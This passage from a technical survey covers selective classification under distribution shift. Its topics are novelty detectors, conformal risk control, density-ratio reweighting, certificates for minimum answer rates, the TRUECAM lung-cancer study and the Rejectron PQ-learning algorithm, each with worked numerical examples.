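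Together the monitors cut the joint error almost in half, but mainly by rejecting two images in five. The selective error fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The monitor of image properties, the only pure novelty detector of the three, did barely better than rejecting images at random, since the model was wrong on 21% of the images the monitor rejected and on 20.2% of all images.

On deliberately corrupted images, the same novelty detector was too strict with some kinds of corruption and too lenient with others. It rejected nearly every image with mild random noise, although the model would have been right on 68% of them. On images with medium frosted blur, the model was wrong 39% of the time, and the detector accepted about 85% of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

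### Calibrating after filtering

Adding a detector removes some of the classifier's answers. Like a stricter confidence threshold, this never raises the joint error but can raise the selective error. A limit on selective error that the hospital certified without the detector may therefore no longer hold once the detector is added.

The hospital should therefore fix the detector first, run it on the calibration scans and calibrate the predictor on those that pass. Even then, how the hospital sets the detector's threshold matters for prediction sets. Suppose it accepts a new scan that looks at least as familiar as the 950th most familiar of 999 calibration scans. Only the calibration scans helped to set the threshold, so swapping the new scan with one of them could change which scans pass. This breaks the symmetry that the conformal argument needs.

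*Selective Conformal Risk Control* restores it by ranking all 1,000 scans together, including the new one, and accepting the 950 most familiar. However, the system has to recompute the thresholds for every new scan. A hospital with enough data can avoid this by setting the detector's threshold on a separate set of familiar scans.

### Controlling false alarms and set coverage together

Setting one threshold after the other works, but the hospital may prefer to choose both from the same data and get a single guarantee for the pair. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to do this with Learn then Test, the method used in section 4 to certify one confidence threshold. Here each candidate is a pair of thresholds. The detector's threshold determines whether a scan is flagged. If the scan passes, the other threshold determines which labels enter its prediction set, which always includes the most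 likely label.

The hospital sets two limits, for example a false alarm rate of at most 5% and a miss rate of at most 1% for the prediction sets of unflagged scans. For each pair of thresholds, the null hypothesis is that the pair exceeds at least one limit. The hospital computes a p-value for each limit and keeps the larger. The larger p-value is valid because, if a pair exceeds a limit, the p-value for that limit is rarely small, and the larger of the two is at least as big.

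Suppose a pair flags 300 of 8,000 calibration scans, and 60 of the other 7,700 prediction sets miss the correct label. A false-alarm rate of 5% would lead to about 400 flags, so the p-value for false alarms is far below 0.001. A miss rate of 1% would lead to about 77 misses, and the probability of 60 or fewer would be about 0.03. The pair's p-value is the larger of the two, about 0.03. That is low enough for a single test with a 10% risk of a false certificate, but not for a Bonferroni correction over a hundred pairs, which would require a p-value of 0.001 or less.

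Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a grid of about a million pairs, for which that correction would be too strict to be useful. They gave promising pairs a share of the permitted risk, and when a pair passed, they moved its share to neighbouring pairs on the grid. The guarantee covers all the pairs that pass, so the user can pick whichever gives the smallest prediction sets or flags the most outliers in a sample.

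The experiment used 8,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, the limits above and a permitted risk of 10%. The chosen pair violated a limit in about 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as the theory allows. The detector flagged more than 99% of images from ImageNet, but the guarantee does not cover that figure.

### One score for low confidence and novelty

The detector and the confidence threshold have so far worked separately, so the system answers a scan that only just passes both tests. A combined rule can reject such a scan for being both somewhat unfamiliar and somewhat ambiguous. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive the best such rule for given penalties on each kind of mistake.

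Suppose unfamiliar inputs come from a source U with density u(x). Let a be the cost of rejecting a familiar input, b the cost of answering an unfamiliar one and 1 − a − b the cost of misreading a familiar one, and let r(x) be the probability that the classifier misreads x if x is familiar. At a given x, answering costs (1 − a − b) × r(x) × p(x) + b × u(x), while rejecting costs a × p(x). Dividing by p(x) shows that the system should reject x when

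(1 − a − b) × r(x) + b × u(x)/p(x) > a

With a = b = 0.1, if a scan has a 5% chance of error, the system rejects it when u(x)/p(x) is above 0.6. If the chance of error is 12%, the threshold drops to 0.04, and above 12.5% the system rejects the scan however familiar it is. Setting b to zero gives a version of Chow's rule, and setting a + b to 1 gives a pure novelty detector.

The novelty part of the score is closely related to the density ratio in the inequality. If a share π of the traffic comes from U and the rest from P, then q(x)/p(x) equals 1 − π + π × u(x)/p(x). With π = 10%, q(x)/p(x) exceeds L = 3 exactly when u(x)/p(x) exceeds 21.

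Confidence cannot replace this ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example in which all the known classes are equally likely for every input. With two known diseases, the classifier's confidence is 50% for every patient, whether the patient's chance of having a new disease is 1% or 99%, so a confidence threshold rejects either every patient or none. Franc and colleagues derive a rule of the same additive form for the case where the system must accept a minimum share of familiar inputs. Both groups conclude that SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies a confidence score by a function of a novelty score, is not optimal in general.

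In practice, r(x) and u(x)/p(x) are unknown, so the plug-in rule uses estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues used the softmax probability to estimate the chance of error and an existing detector's score to estimate the ratio. They compared methods by a weighted error, averaged over different answer rates, that counted answering an unfamiliar image three times as heavily as misclassifying a familiar one. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, one version of the plug-in rule had a weighted error of 0.204, compared with 0.270 for the better version of SIRC and 0.318 for confidence alone. With textures as the unfamiliar images, the same version of the plug-in rule did worse than confidence alone, at 0.461 compared with 0.350.

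The choice of detector score mattered just as much on ImageNet. With one score, the plug-in rule was the best method on five of eight unfamiliar sets, but with another it was worse than confidence alone on all eight. The optimal formula adds the two quantities correctly, but using a poor estimate of the ratio can give worse results than leaving the ratio out.

Narasimhan and colleagues also trained a version on unlabelled images that included unfamiliar ones, like those a hospital might collect while using the system. When the unfamiliar images in training and testing came from the same source, this version performed best on five of seven sets. When they came from different sources, the versions trained only on familiar images often did better.

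## Measured error on answered inputs after the distribution changes

The composition inequality bounds errors after a shift, but actual errors may be well below that bound. To measure them, researchers usually set a threshold on data from P, then run the system on data from Q without changing the threshold. In several such experiments, the selective error rose far above its target limit, and most of the fixes that worked also reduced the answer rate.

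### Confidence scores on corrupted images and another hospital's slides

A shift can raise the selective error by causing more mistakes overall or by making the model's confidence less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, separate these effects by comparing each classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but is always more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. If a shift lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%, the ideal classifier can still answer 80% of inputs without a mistake. At an answer rate of 90%, it would be right on 80 of every 90 answers, or about 89%. The gap between this figure and the real classifier's accuracy at the same answer rate is the loss that lower overall accuracy doesn't explain.

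Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap for CIFAR-10 classifiers on artificially corrupted images and for a cancer detector on pathology slides from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. The gap was wider on the new hospital's slides, and it grew with more severe corruption. Abstaining on low-confidence inputs therefore removed fewer of the avoidable mistakes than before the shift, and a stricter threshold gave less protection than expected from the calibration data. Rabanser and Papernot recommend combining selective prediction with shift detection or with a confidence score that ranks answers more robustly.

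### Thresholds moved between driving conditions

A threshold can also fail when the ranking has not worsened. Patel and Jung found examples when they moved thresholds between conditions in their traffic study. Their system combines four separately trained networks and rejects a detected car if an uncertainty score is too high. One score measures how much the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ, and the other measures the uncertainty about whether anything is there. Patel and Jung chose each threshold with Learn then Test. In the new condition, they calculated a confidence interval for the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. They counted the threshold as having failed if the whole interval lay above the error limit.

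With an error limit of 10%, thresholds chosen for nearby cars exceeded the limit on distant ones, and thresholds chosen in clear weather exceeded it in rain. This happened for at least one of the two scores on at least four of five random splits of the data. Thresholds chosen for distant cars met the limit on nearby ones, and thresholds chosen in rain met it in clear weather, on every split. But with a limit of 1%, a threshold chosen for distant cars exceeded the limit on nearby ones in three of five splits of one dataset, so choosing a threshold under harder conditions does not always make it safer.

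These results come from treating single frames as independent, which is the problem described in section 1. With whole recordings as the units, only 5 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. By the binomial calculation in section 1, with a 2.5% risk, showing that a threshold meets a 1% limit would have taken at least 368 recordings without an error. The larger of the two datasets had 67 recordings available for the test.

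The networks' uncertainty about whether a car was there separated correct from wrong detections as well in rain as in clear weather, with AUROCs of 0.856 and 0.844. But 42% of detections were wrong in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather. If a threshold accepted half of the correct detections and 5% of the wrong ones in both conditions, the share of accepted detections that are wrong would rise from 4.7% in clear weather to 6.8% in rain, even with the same AUROC. The measured increase was larger, from 9% to 17%, partly because the wrong detections were also spread differently across frames.

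The results were even more misleading when Patel and Jung moved a threshold from one dataset to the other. AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.905, yet the threshold failed at every limit they could test. Scores were generally lower on the new dataset, so the old threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections there, compared with 8% on the original dataset. Each dataset had its own trained networks, so the experiment shows the danger of copying a threshold between systems but provides little evidence about moving one system to a new place.

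The transferred thresholds that passed at the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the same condition they were used in typically kept no more than 33%, so the shift was not the main reason for this loss.

### Repair by density-ratio weighting

Under covariate shift, a hospital can reuse its old labels by giving each calibration scan a weight w equal to the density ratio. To check a limit α on the selective error, it can adapt the cost from section 4. A wrong answer adds w × (1 − α) to a total, a correct answer subtracts w × α, and an abstention adds nothing. The limit holds on Q exactly when the expected total is zero or less. At a 10% limit, for example, one wrong answer cancels out nine correct answers of the same weight. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) build a certificate on this total by adding a margin for sampling error.

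Priye and colleagues tested reweighting on a classifier that sorts users' requests by intent, with a 10% limit on selective error (the share of answers that are wrong). They raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which match none of the classifier's intents, to 30%. With the old threshold, selective error rose to 24.7%. Exact reweighting lowered it to 6.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

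Part of this loss comes from having less calibration data. Priye and colleagues applied the weights by discarding calibration examples at random until the mix matched the new traffic. Only 6.25% of requests in their original pool were out of scope. Raising that share to 30% requires discarding about five-sixths of the in-scope requests, which leaves about a fifth of the data. The new threshold has to be stricter both because the traffic is harder and because a smaller sample needs a larger margin.

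In practice, engineers don't know the exact weights, so Priye and colleagues estimated them with a second classifier trained to distinguish old traffic from new. With these estimates, the system answered more requests (68.7%), but its precision was 0.867, below the target.

Reweighting also needs calibration data that resemble the new inputs. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested this with prediction intervals, the numerical counterpart of prediction sets. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, each with three degrees of shift. The mildest was a random split. In the intermediate shift, the new data were skewed towards one end of a physical variable but still overlapped with the old data. In the hardest, the new data lay outside the old range, such as concrete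 older than any specimen in the old data, or came from a new regime, such as a jet engine with a new kind of fault.

The intervals had a target coverage of 95%. On random splits, conformal methods reached at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under the hardest shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval averaged between 40% and 75%. None of them was consistently best across datasets, and carefully tuning a method's settings on data from before the shift did not help. Improvements on those data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under the hardest shift.

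The remaining method, weighted conformal prediction, stayed close to 95% on the points it answered but gave no usable interval for 85% of points. The new input's own weight causes these abstentions, as it did with the weighted p-values in section 3. If the calibration examples have a total weight of 999, an input with a weight above about 53 carries more than 5% of the combined weight, and only an infinitely wide interval can then guarantee 95% coverage. When Lawal and colleagues repeated the test with exact weights, the method abstained just as often because it still had too few relevant calibration examples.

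Even the few answers the method gave were not always reliable. On the concrete dataset, its intervals contained the true strength for only 67% of the points it answered. Other methods did not abstain, but their intervals were no more useful to an engineer than an abstention. Some Gaussian processes, models that become less certain far from their training data, reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the entire range of the quantity they were predicting.

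### Concept shift needs new labels

Weighting cannot correct for pure concept shift, because every density ratio stays at 1. Priye and colleagues simulated this shift by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. When they changed 5% of such answers, recalibrating on newly labelled requests raised precision to 0.913 at an answer rate of 51.7%. When they changed 10%, none of the runs produced a certificate, probably because about a tenth of even the most confident answers were now wrong, so no threshold could comfortably meet a 10% error limit.

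Someone also has to notice that the old labels are out of date before collecting new ones. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that obtained correct answers for 5% of the traffic and checked for a change at 40 checkpoints. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers had become errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe is one labelled request, 2,000 probes correspond to about 40,000 requests. The monitor could eventually have triggered a recalibration, but it could not have protected users who had already received answers.

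### The cost of a minimum answer rate

A hospital may need its classifier to handle a minimum share of scans, for instance because it has too few radiologists to read the rest. The certificates discussed so far don't guarantee this. Liu and colleagues study what it takes to certify both a minimum answer rate and a limit on selective error after covariate shift.

Suppose the classifier has a 2% chance of error on half of the scans it receives in use and a 30% chance on the other half, and its error rate on the scans it answers must not exceed 10%. It can answer all the easy scans, plus hard scans making up 20% of all traffic. Its errors then amount to 1% + 6% = 7% of traffic, which is 10% of the 70% it answers. Answering a larger share of traffic would exceed the limit.

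The amount of data needed depends on how close the required answer rate β is to this maximum. Write s for the distance between them and κ for how far the error rate of the last scans admitted exceeds the limit, which is 30% − 10% = 20 percentage points here. Leaving out constant factors and logarithms, the certificate needs

labelled examples from P: β/(κs)²

unlabelled inputs from Q: β/s²

The hospital needs labels to measure errors, but it can measure the answer rate by counting the new scans that pass the threshold. With a minimum of 60%, s is 10 points. Raising the minimum to 65% halves s and multiplies both requirements by about 4.3. Liu and colleagues confirmed the requirement for labels in simulations designed to match the theory, where the number of labels needed grew almost exactly in proportion to 1/s². It grew somewhat more slowly in two other kinds of simulation.

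This much data is enough if the hospital knows the density ratio of every input. If it knows only that the ratio never exceeds some number, such as 2, no amount of data is enough in general. Liu and colleagues prove this for a 50% limit on selective error and a 50% minimum answer rate. However large the samples are, there is a case where the highest achievable answer rate is 25 percentage points above the minimum, but every valid method withholds the certificate at least half the time.

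As a simpler example, suppose a classifier answers everything and errs on 10% of inputs from P, and its errors are scattered unpredictably over an enormous number of possible inputs. If Q is the same as P, the error rate stays at 10%, but if every input the classifier gets wrong is twice as common under Q, the rate is 20%. Because there are so many possible inputs, practically none will appear in both the labelled sample from P and the unlabelled sample from Q, so the hospital sees the same kind of data in either case. A method that certifies a 15% limit when the error rate is 10% will also certify it when the rate is 20%.

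The hospital can get around this by dividing inputs in advance into groups within which the ratio is constant, such as age bands if only patients' ages have changed. It then estimates each group's ratio by counting and adds a margin for estimation error. Liu and colleagues tested this method in 1,024 simulated settings. It issued certificates in 583 settings with exact ratios, but in only 8 with estimated ratios. Neither version certified a system that broke a limit.

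The margin therefore had a major drawback, but a version that omitted it and treated the estimated ratios as exact broke a limit significantly more often than allowed in 662 settings. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction did so in 40, although it does not guarantee that both requirements are met. The version with the margin also depends on choosing the groups well. When Liu and colleagues deliberately made the ratio vary within groups in a way that favoured errors, the version with estimated ratios certified systems that broke the limits.

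The method issued no certificate for a question-answering system calibrated on one collection of questions, SQuAD, and intended for questions about news articles. A later analysis suggested that the highest achievable answer rate was below the required minimum. If so, more data would not have helped, and the operator would have needed a better model or a lower minimum.

### A worked example in cancer diagnosis

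TRUECAM is a wrapper for cancer classifiers that combines novelty detection, filtering of uninformative image regions and conformal prediction sets. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on distinguishing two kinds of lung cancer in microscope slides. Each slide is so large that the software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of tiles.

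TRUECAM modifies the network so that tiles that look very different get very different features. This is meant to prevent the overlap described in section 2, where the network gave dogs features similar to those of cats. TRUECAM also replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the training tiles.

To filter the training tiles, Zhang and colleagues sorted them into three clusters. Two each consisted mostly of tiles from one kind of cancer, and the third was a mixture. They discarded the mixed cluster, which contained two-thirds of all training tiles, and retrained the network. A pathologist who examined two slides found that the tiles the method classified as ambiguous showed tissue such as inflamed lung or connective tissue, which does not help to distinguish the cancers. The system then averages the predictions for the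 remaining tiles and forms a prediction set for each patient. If the set contains both cancers, the system abstains and a pathologist decides.

The original network misclassified 14 of 89 test patients. With 95% prediction sets, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than 4. Its joint error was about 4% and its selective error about 5%.

Zhang and colleagues then added an equal number of slides of healthy lung tissue, for which neither cancer is a correct answer. Without a detector, set coverage fell to 47.7%. The mixture alone explains this drop, since 95% coverage on half of the slides and none on the other half gives 47.5%. A detector that caught 98% of the healthy slides raised coverage to 93.1% on the slides that passed, but it also flagged 13.1% of the cancer slides. To account for the healthy slides the detector missed, Zhang and colleagues used conformal risk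 control, which enlarges the prediction sets as more such slides get through. Coverage then stayed close to 95% whatever the proportion of healthy slides, but abstentions increased.

These results depend on knowing what the unfamiliar slides look like. Zhang and colleagues set the detector's threshold using the healthy slides themselves, and they warn that other unfamiliar slides in deployment may fall outside the range they calibrated for. They also used such slides to choose the detection score, and the better score differed between models. For the original network, a score based on class probabilities had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.910 for the Gaussian process's uncertainty. For CONCH, a large pretrained pathology model, the uncertainty score did better, with an AUROC of 0.993 compared with 0.854 for the probability score.

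TRUECAM's tests on other patients provide limited evidence about distribution shift. For a second American collection of slides, Zhang and colleagues kept the trained network but recalibrated the prediction sets with labelled data from 100 of the new patients, which is why the sets reached their target coverage. For 3,123 slides from a hospital in Hong Kong, they trained new classifiers on part of the hospital's own data. This shows that the procedure works in another hospital, but not that a classifier trained elsewhere would keep its error rate there.

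### Warnings and the cost of repair

The table compares the shifts for which researchers measured both a repair and its effect on the answer rate.

| Change | Detectable without labels? | Repair | Inputs answered after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| More out-of-scope requests (Priye and colleagues) | Yes | Exact reweighting | 46% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong (Priye and colleagues) | No | New labels | 52% |
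| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong (Priye and colleagues) | No | None found | 0% |
| Engineering data outside the old range (Lawal and colleagues) | Yes | Weighted intervals | 2% |
| Healthy tissue among cancer slides (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Detector set with such tissue | At most 87% of cancer slides |

A shift that is easy to notice can still be hard to correct for. Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 98% of the engineering data outside the old range, which made the shift hard to miss but left almost no predictions to use. The changes in the intent classifier's correct answers were much smaller and were not visible in the requests themselves.

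TRUECAM kept the most answers because the cancer slides had not changed. Once the detector had removed most of the healthy tissue, the remaining slides were close to the calibration distribution, and the old guarantee nearly held again. In the other cases, the inputs the system was supposed to answer had become harder, had moved out of range or had different correct answers than before, so removing a few foreign inputs could not have restored the guarantee.

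## Learning to reject when the test inputs are arbitrary

The repairs described so far all require some knowledge of how Q differs from P, such as the density ratio or a sample of labelled inputs from Q. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves an error bound that holds for every Q, including one chosen by an adversary. The method uses a batch of unlabelled inputs from Q to choose where to abstain, and it assumes a known limit on how complicated the rule linking inputs to correct answers can be. This framework is called PQ learning.

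### Intervals on a line

Suppose a blood test gives a single number, and a patient has a disease exactly when that number lies between two unknown limits. The learner receives the numbers and correct diagnoses of some patients from P and must diagnose patients from Q.

If several of the training patients have the disease, any value between two of them means disease, and any value beyond the nearest healthy patient on either side means health. The diagnosis is uncertain only in the two gaps between the outermost diseased patients and their healthy neighbours. A learner that abstains in these gaps makes no errors under any Q, but one that has to answer everywhere could get every patient wrong, because Q might lie entirely in a part of a gap where its answer is wrong.

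Abstention alone is not enough if all 999 training patients are healthy. Their values divide the line into 1,000 gaps, and the disease interval could lie in any of them. If the learner answers "healthy" everywhere, it will be right about almost all patients from P, but every patient from Q may fall inside the interval. If it abstains in every gap, it answers for almost no one, and the training data provide no basis for choosing one gap over another.

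The learner can use unlabelled test inputs to choose the gaps in which it abstains. Suppose it is given the values of 1,000 patients from Q, abstains in every gap that contains more than 10 of them, and answers "healthy" elsewhere. The disease interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 10 errors on these patients, or 1%. At most 90 gaps can contain 11 or more of the patients. An average gap holds 0.1% of P, so abstaining in 90 average gaps rejects about 9% of future patients from P. If the learner allows 20 errors instead of 10, it abstains in at most 47 gaps.

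The example also shows why a repeated-error attack can work against a rule that judges each input separately and that the engineers fixed before seeing the test inputs. An adversary finds one input that the system answers wrongly and submits it repeatedly. Every copy passes the detector and the confidence threshold, as the original did, so the error rate on Q can reach 100%. This is a deliberate version of the 200 near-copies in section 2.

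### The definition of PQ learning

A PQ learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier and a rule for when to abstain, which together must satisfy

joint error on Q + rejection rate on P ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of both samples. The rejection rate is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. The condition must hold for all distributions P and Q and for every labelling rule in a known class, and the n it requires may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

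It may seem odd to limit rejections on P when the system will receive inputs from Q. But no learner can promise to answer many inputs from Q, because all of Q may lie where the training data leave the answer open. Limiting rejections on P rules out the trivial solution of always abstaining. It also limits rejections on Q as far as the two distributions overlap:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q

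The total variation distance is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The inequality holds because one can sample from Q by sampling from P and then changing the result with probability equal to this distance.

In section 1's covariate shift example, older patients made up 20% of P and 70% of Q. If nothing else changed, the total variation distance is 50%, so a system that rejects 1.5% of P rejects at most 51.5% of Q. Splitting the inputs by density ratio, as in the composition inequality, gives a much better bound. Among inputs whose ratio is at most L, the rejected share of Q is at most L times the rejection rate on P. The ratio here never exceeds 3.5, so the system rejects at most 5.25% of Q.

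Because the guarantee covers the joint error, the selective error can still be high if the system rejects most of Q.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an algorithm called Rejectron is a PQ learner for any class of finite VC dimension. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples. Since the true rule belongs to the class, h can fit all of them.
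2. Search the class for a rival classifier that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the best rival disagrees with h on no more than a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject all inputs on which the rival and h disagree, including future ones, and return to step 2.

With 999 healthy training patients, h might predict "healthy" everywhere. Every rival is then an interval inside one gap, and the algorithm rejects the most crowded parts of the gaps first.

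Step 2 can use the same training procedure as step 1. The algorithm builds an artificial dataset that contains each training input n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each remaining test input once with the opposite label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the best rival. It never disagrees with h on a training input, because that would add n + 1 errors, while disagreeing with h on all n test inputs would avoid at most n.

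The error bound follows from the fact that the true rule is a possible rival to h, as it agrees with h on all the training inputs. If h answered more than a share ε of the test inputs wrongly, the true rule would disagree with it on all of those, and the algorithm could not have stopped. When the algorithm does stop, the joint error on the test batch is therefore at most ε. This part of the argument uses no probability and holds for any choice of test inputs.

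The bound on rejections relies on the fact that Rejectron never rejects a training input, since every rival agrees with h on all of them. Each round also removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and the final abstention rule combines a limited number of classifiers. On any 2n inputs, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (2n)^d labellings, so h and T rivals from that class can produce at most about (2n)^(d(T+1)) patterns of rejection.

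Now imagine drawing 2n inputs from P and splitting them at random into a training half and a fresh half. If some pattern rejects s of the 2n inputs, the chance that all s land in the fresh half is at most 2^(−s). For large s, this probability is tiny even after multiplying it by the number of patterns. A rule that rejects no training inputs is therefore unlikely to reject many fresh inputs from P. Leaving out a small term for the risk δ, the calculation gives

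rejection rate on fresh inputs from P ≤ 2d × log₂(2n) / (nε)

A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rejections, as with the gaps on the line. The two bounds are equal when ε = √(2d × log₂(2n)/n).

### The size of the guarantee

The result for the test batch itself holds even against an adversary who knows the training data, the classifier, the true rule and the algorithm, and who can replace any of the batch's inputs. With d = 2, n = 10,000 and a 5% failure probability, Rejectron makes errors on at most 7.6% of the batch and rejects at most 7.6% of the original inputs. If the adversary replaces a tenth of the inputs, Rejectron rejects at most 17.6% of the batch.

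The guarantee for future inputs from Q is weaker, because the batch is only a sample. Let

ε* = √(8d × ln(2n)/n) + 8 × ln(16/δ)/n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the joint error on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P is at most ε*. The table gives the bounds for δ = 5%. Intervals have VC dimension 2, since they can produce every labeling of two points but not the labeling "positive, negative, positive" of three points. Linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, have VC dimension one more than the number of features.

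| Class of rules | Labelled examples (and as many unlabelled inputs) | Joint error on Q, at most | Rejection rate on P, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 10,000 | 26% | 13% |
| Intervals | 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Linear rules with 1,000 features | 1,000,000 | 68% | 34% |
| Linear rules with 1,000 features | 1,000,000,000 | 2.6% | 1.3% |

The bounds shrink roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so halving them takes about four times as much data. When P and Q are the same, the error of ordinary learning shrinks in proportion to d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about twice as much data.

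Part of this gap is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a case in which the expected sum of the two rates is at least ½√(d/(32n)), whatever the learner does. With d = 2 and n = 10,000, the inputs are whole numbers, with P uniform over 1 to 80,000 and Q uniform over the first 400. The unknown rule labels two of those 400 numbers positive and everything else negative.

The training data leave out about 353 of the 400 numbers. If the learner abstains on these, it rejects 0.44% of P. If it labels them all negative, it misses 1.76 of the two positives on average. Each positive makes up 1/400 of Q, so the joint error is also 0.44%. Labelling them all positive would be far worse. More unlabelled inputs wouldn't help, because even a learner that knew Q exactly might not know which numbers are positive.

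The construction confirms the √(d/n) rate up to a logarithmic factor, but not the constants. In this case, the general formula gives a lower bound of 0.125% on the sum, while the upper bounds add up to 39%. Rejectron may therefore do much better in practice than the table suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and then created two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set consisted of new lower-case letters. The rest of the first set consisted of capitals, a natural shift. For the rest of the second set, the researchers imitated the repeated-error attack by finding one misclassified image of each letter and making 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to the brightness of one pixel.

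The comparison method was SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to classify and abstain at the same time without seeing the test set. On the set with capitals, it abstained on 46% of images and made errors on only 0.81% of those it answered. On the set with repeated errors, it abstained on 24%, and its reported error rate was 76.78%. That rate may describe the copies alone, because even if SelectiveNet had misread every copy it answered, only about 48% of all its answers on the mixed set would have been wrong. Either way, abstaining did little to prevent errors on this set.

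The researchers used a simplified form of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that decides where to abstain without using labels. The full variant looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It works with any separately trained classifier, but the search is harder and it may reject inputs unnecessarily. The simplified form trains one classifier to tell training images from test images and rejects those it clearly identifies as test images. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few images from P and had a low error rate on both test sets.

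The experiment shows the value of seeing the whole batch, but it is weak evidence for the theorem, which doesn't cover the simplified form. Thousands of nearly identical images are also easy to recognise as a group. A classifier that separates training inputs from test inputs can fail if the test inputs form a cluster among the training inputs. With linear rules, for example, there may be no straight line that separates the cluster from the training inputs, although Rejectron could still find a rival that gives the cluster a different label.

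### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds for any change in the inputs, provided the rule that labels them stays the same. Its proof uses the true rule as a possible rival. That step fails under concept shift, because the rule that produced the training labels no longer determines which answers are correct.

The true rule must also belong to a known class of finite VC dimension, and few real classifiers come with such a class. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs under both P and Q, then for some classes no learner can guarantee that its joint error on Q and rejection rate on P add up to less than √(η/8), however much data it has. An η of 2%, the error rate in the hospital's original guarantee, makes this minimum 5%, and reducing η to 0.5% only lowers it to 2.5%.

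Rejectron's own guarantee is much weaker in this setting. With η = 2% and unlimited data, it allows a joint error of 44% and a rejection rate of 80% on P. But if the true rule belongs to the class and only the recorded labels are noisy, each wrong with a probability safely below one half, the learner can use additional examples from P to clean the labels before running Rejectron.

Finally, the learner needs the test inputs in advance. This is realistic for work done in batches, such as a nightly review of the day's scans. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that late rejections can also be useful. A website that has to classify images immediately could run the algorithm once a day and send suspicious groups for inspection, and a hospital could discover an unfamiliar disease in scans it has already processed. Late rejections would not undo the harm from answers already given, however. The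 next section covers systems that must decide on each input as it arrives.

A classifier may also abstain mainly on people whom the training data left out. The researchers advise against PQ learning in such cases. For classifying gender from photographs, for example, they would prefer more representative data or no machine learning at all.

### A fixed cost for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade replace the limit on rejections with a fixed penalty c for each abstention, as in Chow's rule, and a penalty of 1 for each error. Their learner considers every rule in the class that fits the training labels and chooses its abstentions to minimize the largest total penalty it could incur if any one of those rules were the true one. This calculation uses only the training data, the test inputs and the class, so the learner doesn't need to know P, Q or the true rule.

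Suppose an adversary replaces a tenth of a batch drawn from P. Someone who knew which inputs the adversary replaced could abstain on exactly those, for an abstention loss of 0.1 × c, and make only the usual small number of errors on the rest. Even without this information, the learner includes this choice of abstentions among those it compares, and it picks the one with the lowest worst-case loss. Its worst-case loss can therefore be no higher than that of abstaining on exactly the replaced inputs.

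For two distributions P and Q, the same reasoning gives

expected cost per input ≤ c × total variation distance + 2d × log₂(3n)/n

With d = 2 and n = 10,000, the last term is 0.6%. In the example with older patients, a cost of c = 0.2 and a distance of 50% give a bound of 10.6%.

A tighter version uses the excess of q(x) over k × p(x), as in the sharper composition inequality in section 5. The first term becomes c times the total excess, and the second grows by a factor of k. With k = 3.5, the older patients produce no excess, so the bound falls to 2.1%. If P and Q have no inputs in common, the bound is slightly above c, the learner's loss if it abstains on every input.

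If P and Q are the same, only the second term remains, and the cost shrinks in proportion to d/n, as in ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the lower bound for PQ learning because Kalai and Kanade's learner minimises its cost on Q and has no separate guarantee for rejections on P. Their bound also holds only on average over samples. They show that a version holding with high probability, such as 95%, for inputs drawn from Q would need a term of order c/√n, because the number of test inputs that fall outside P varies by chance.

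A hospital that knows what a radiologist's time is worth relative to an error may find it easier to set a cost for abstaining than a limit on rejections. But the guarantee still requires that the labeling rule belong to a known class and stay the same, and the learner may answer some inputs incorrectly when abstaining on them would cost more than the expected errors.

### Rejecting a whole batch

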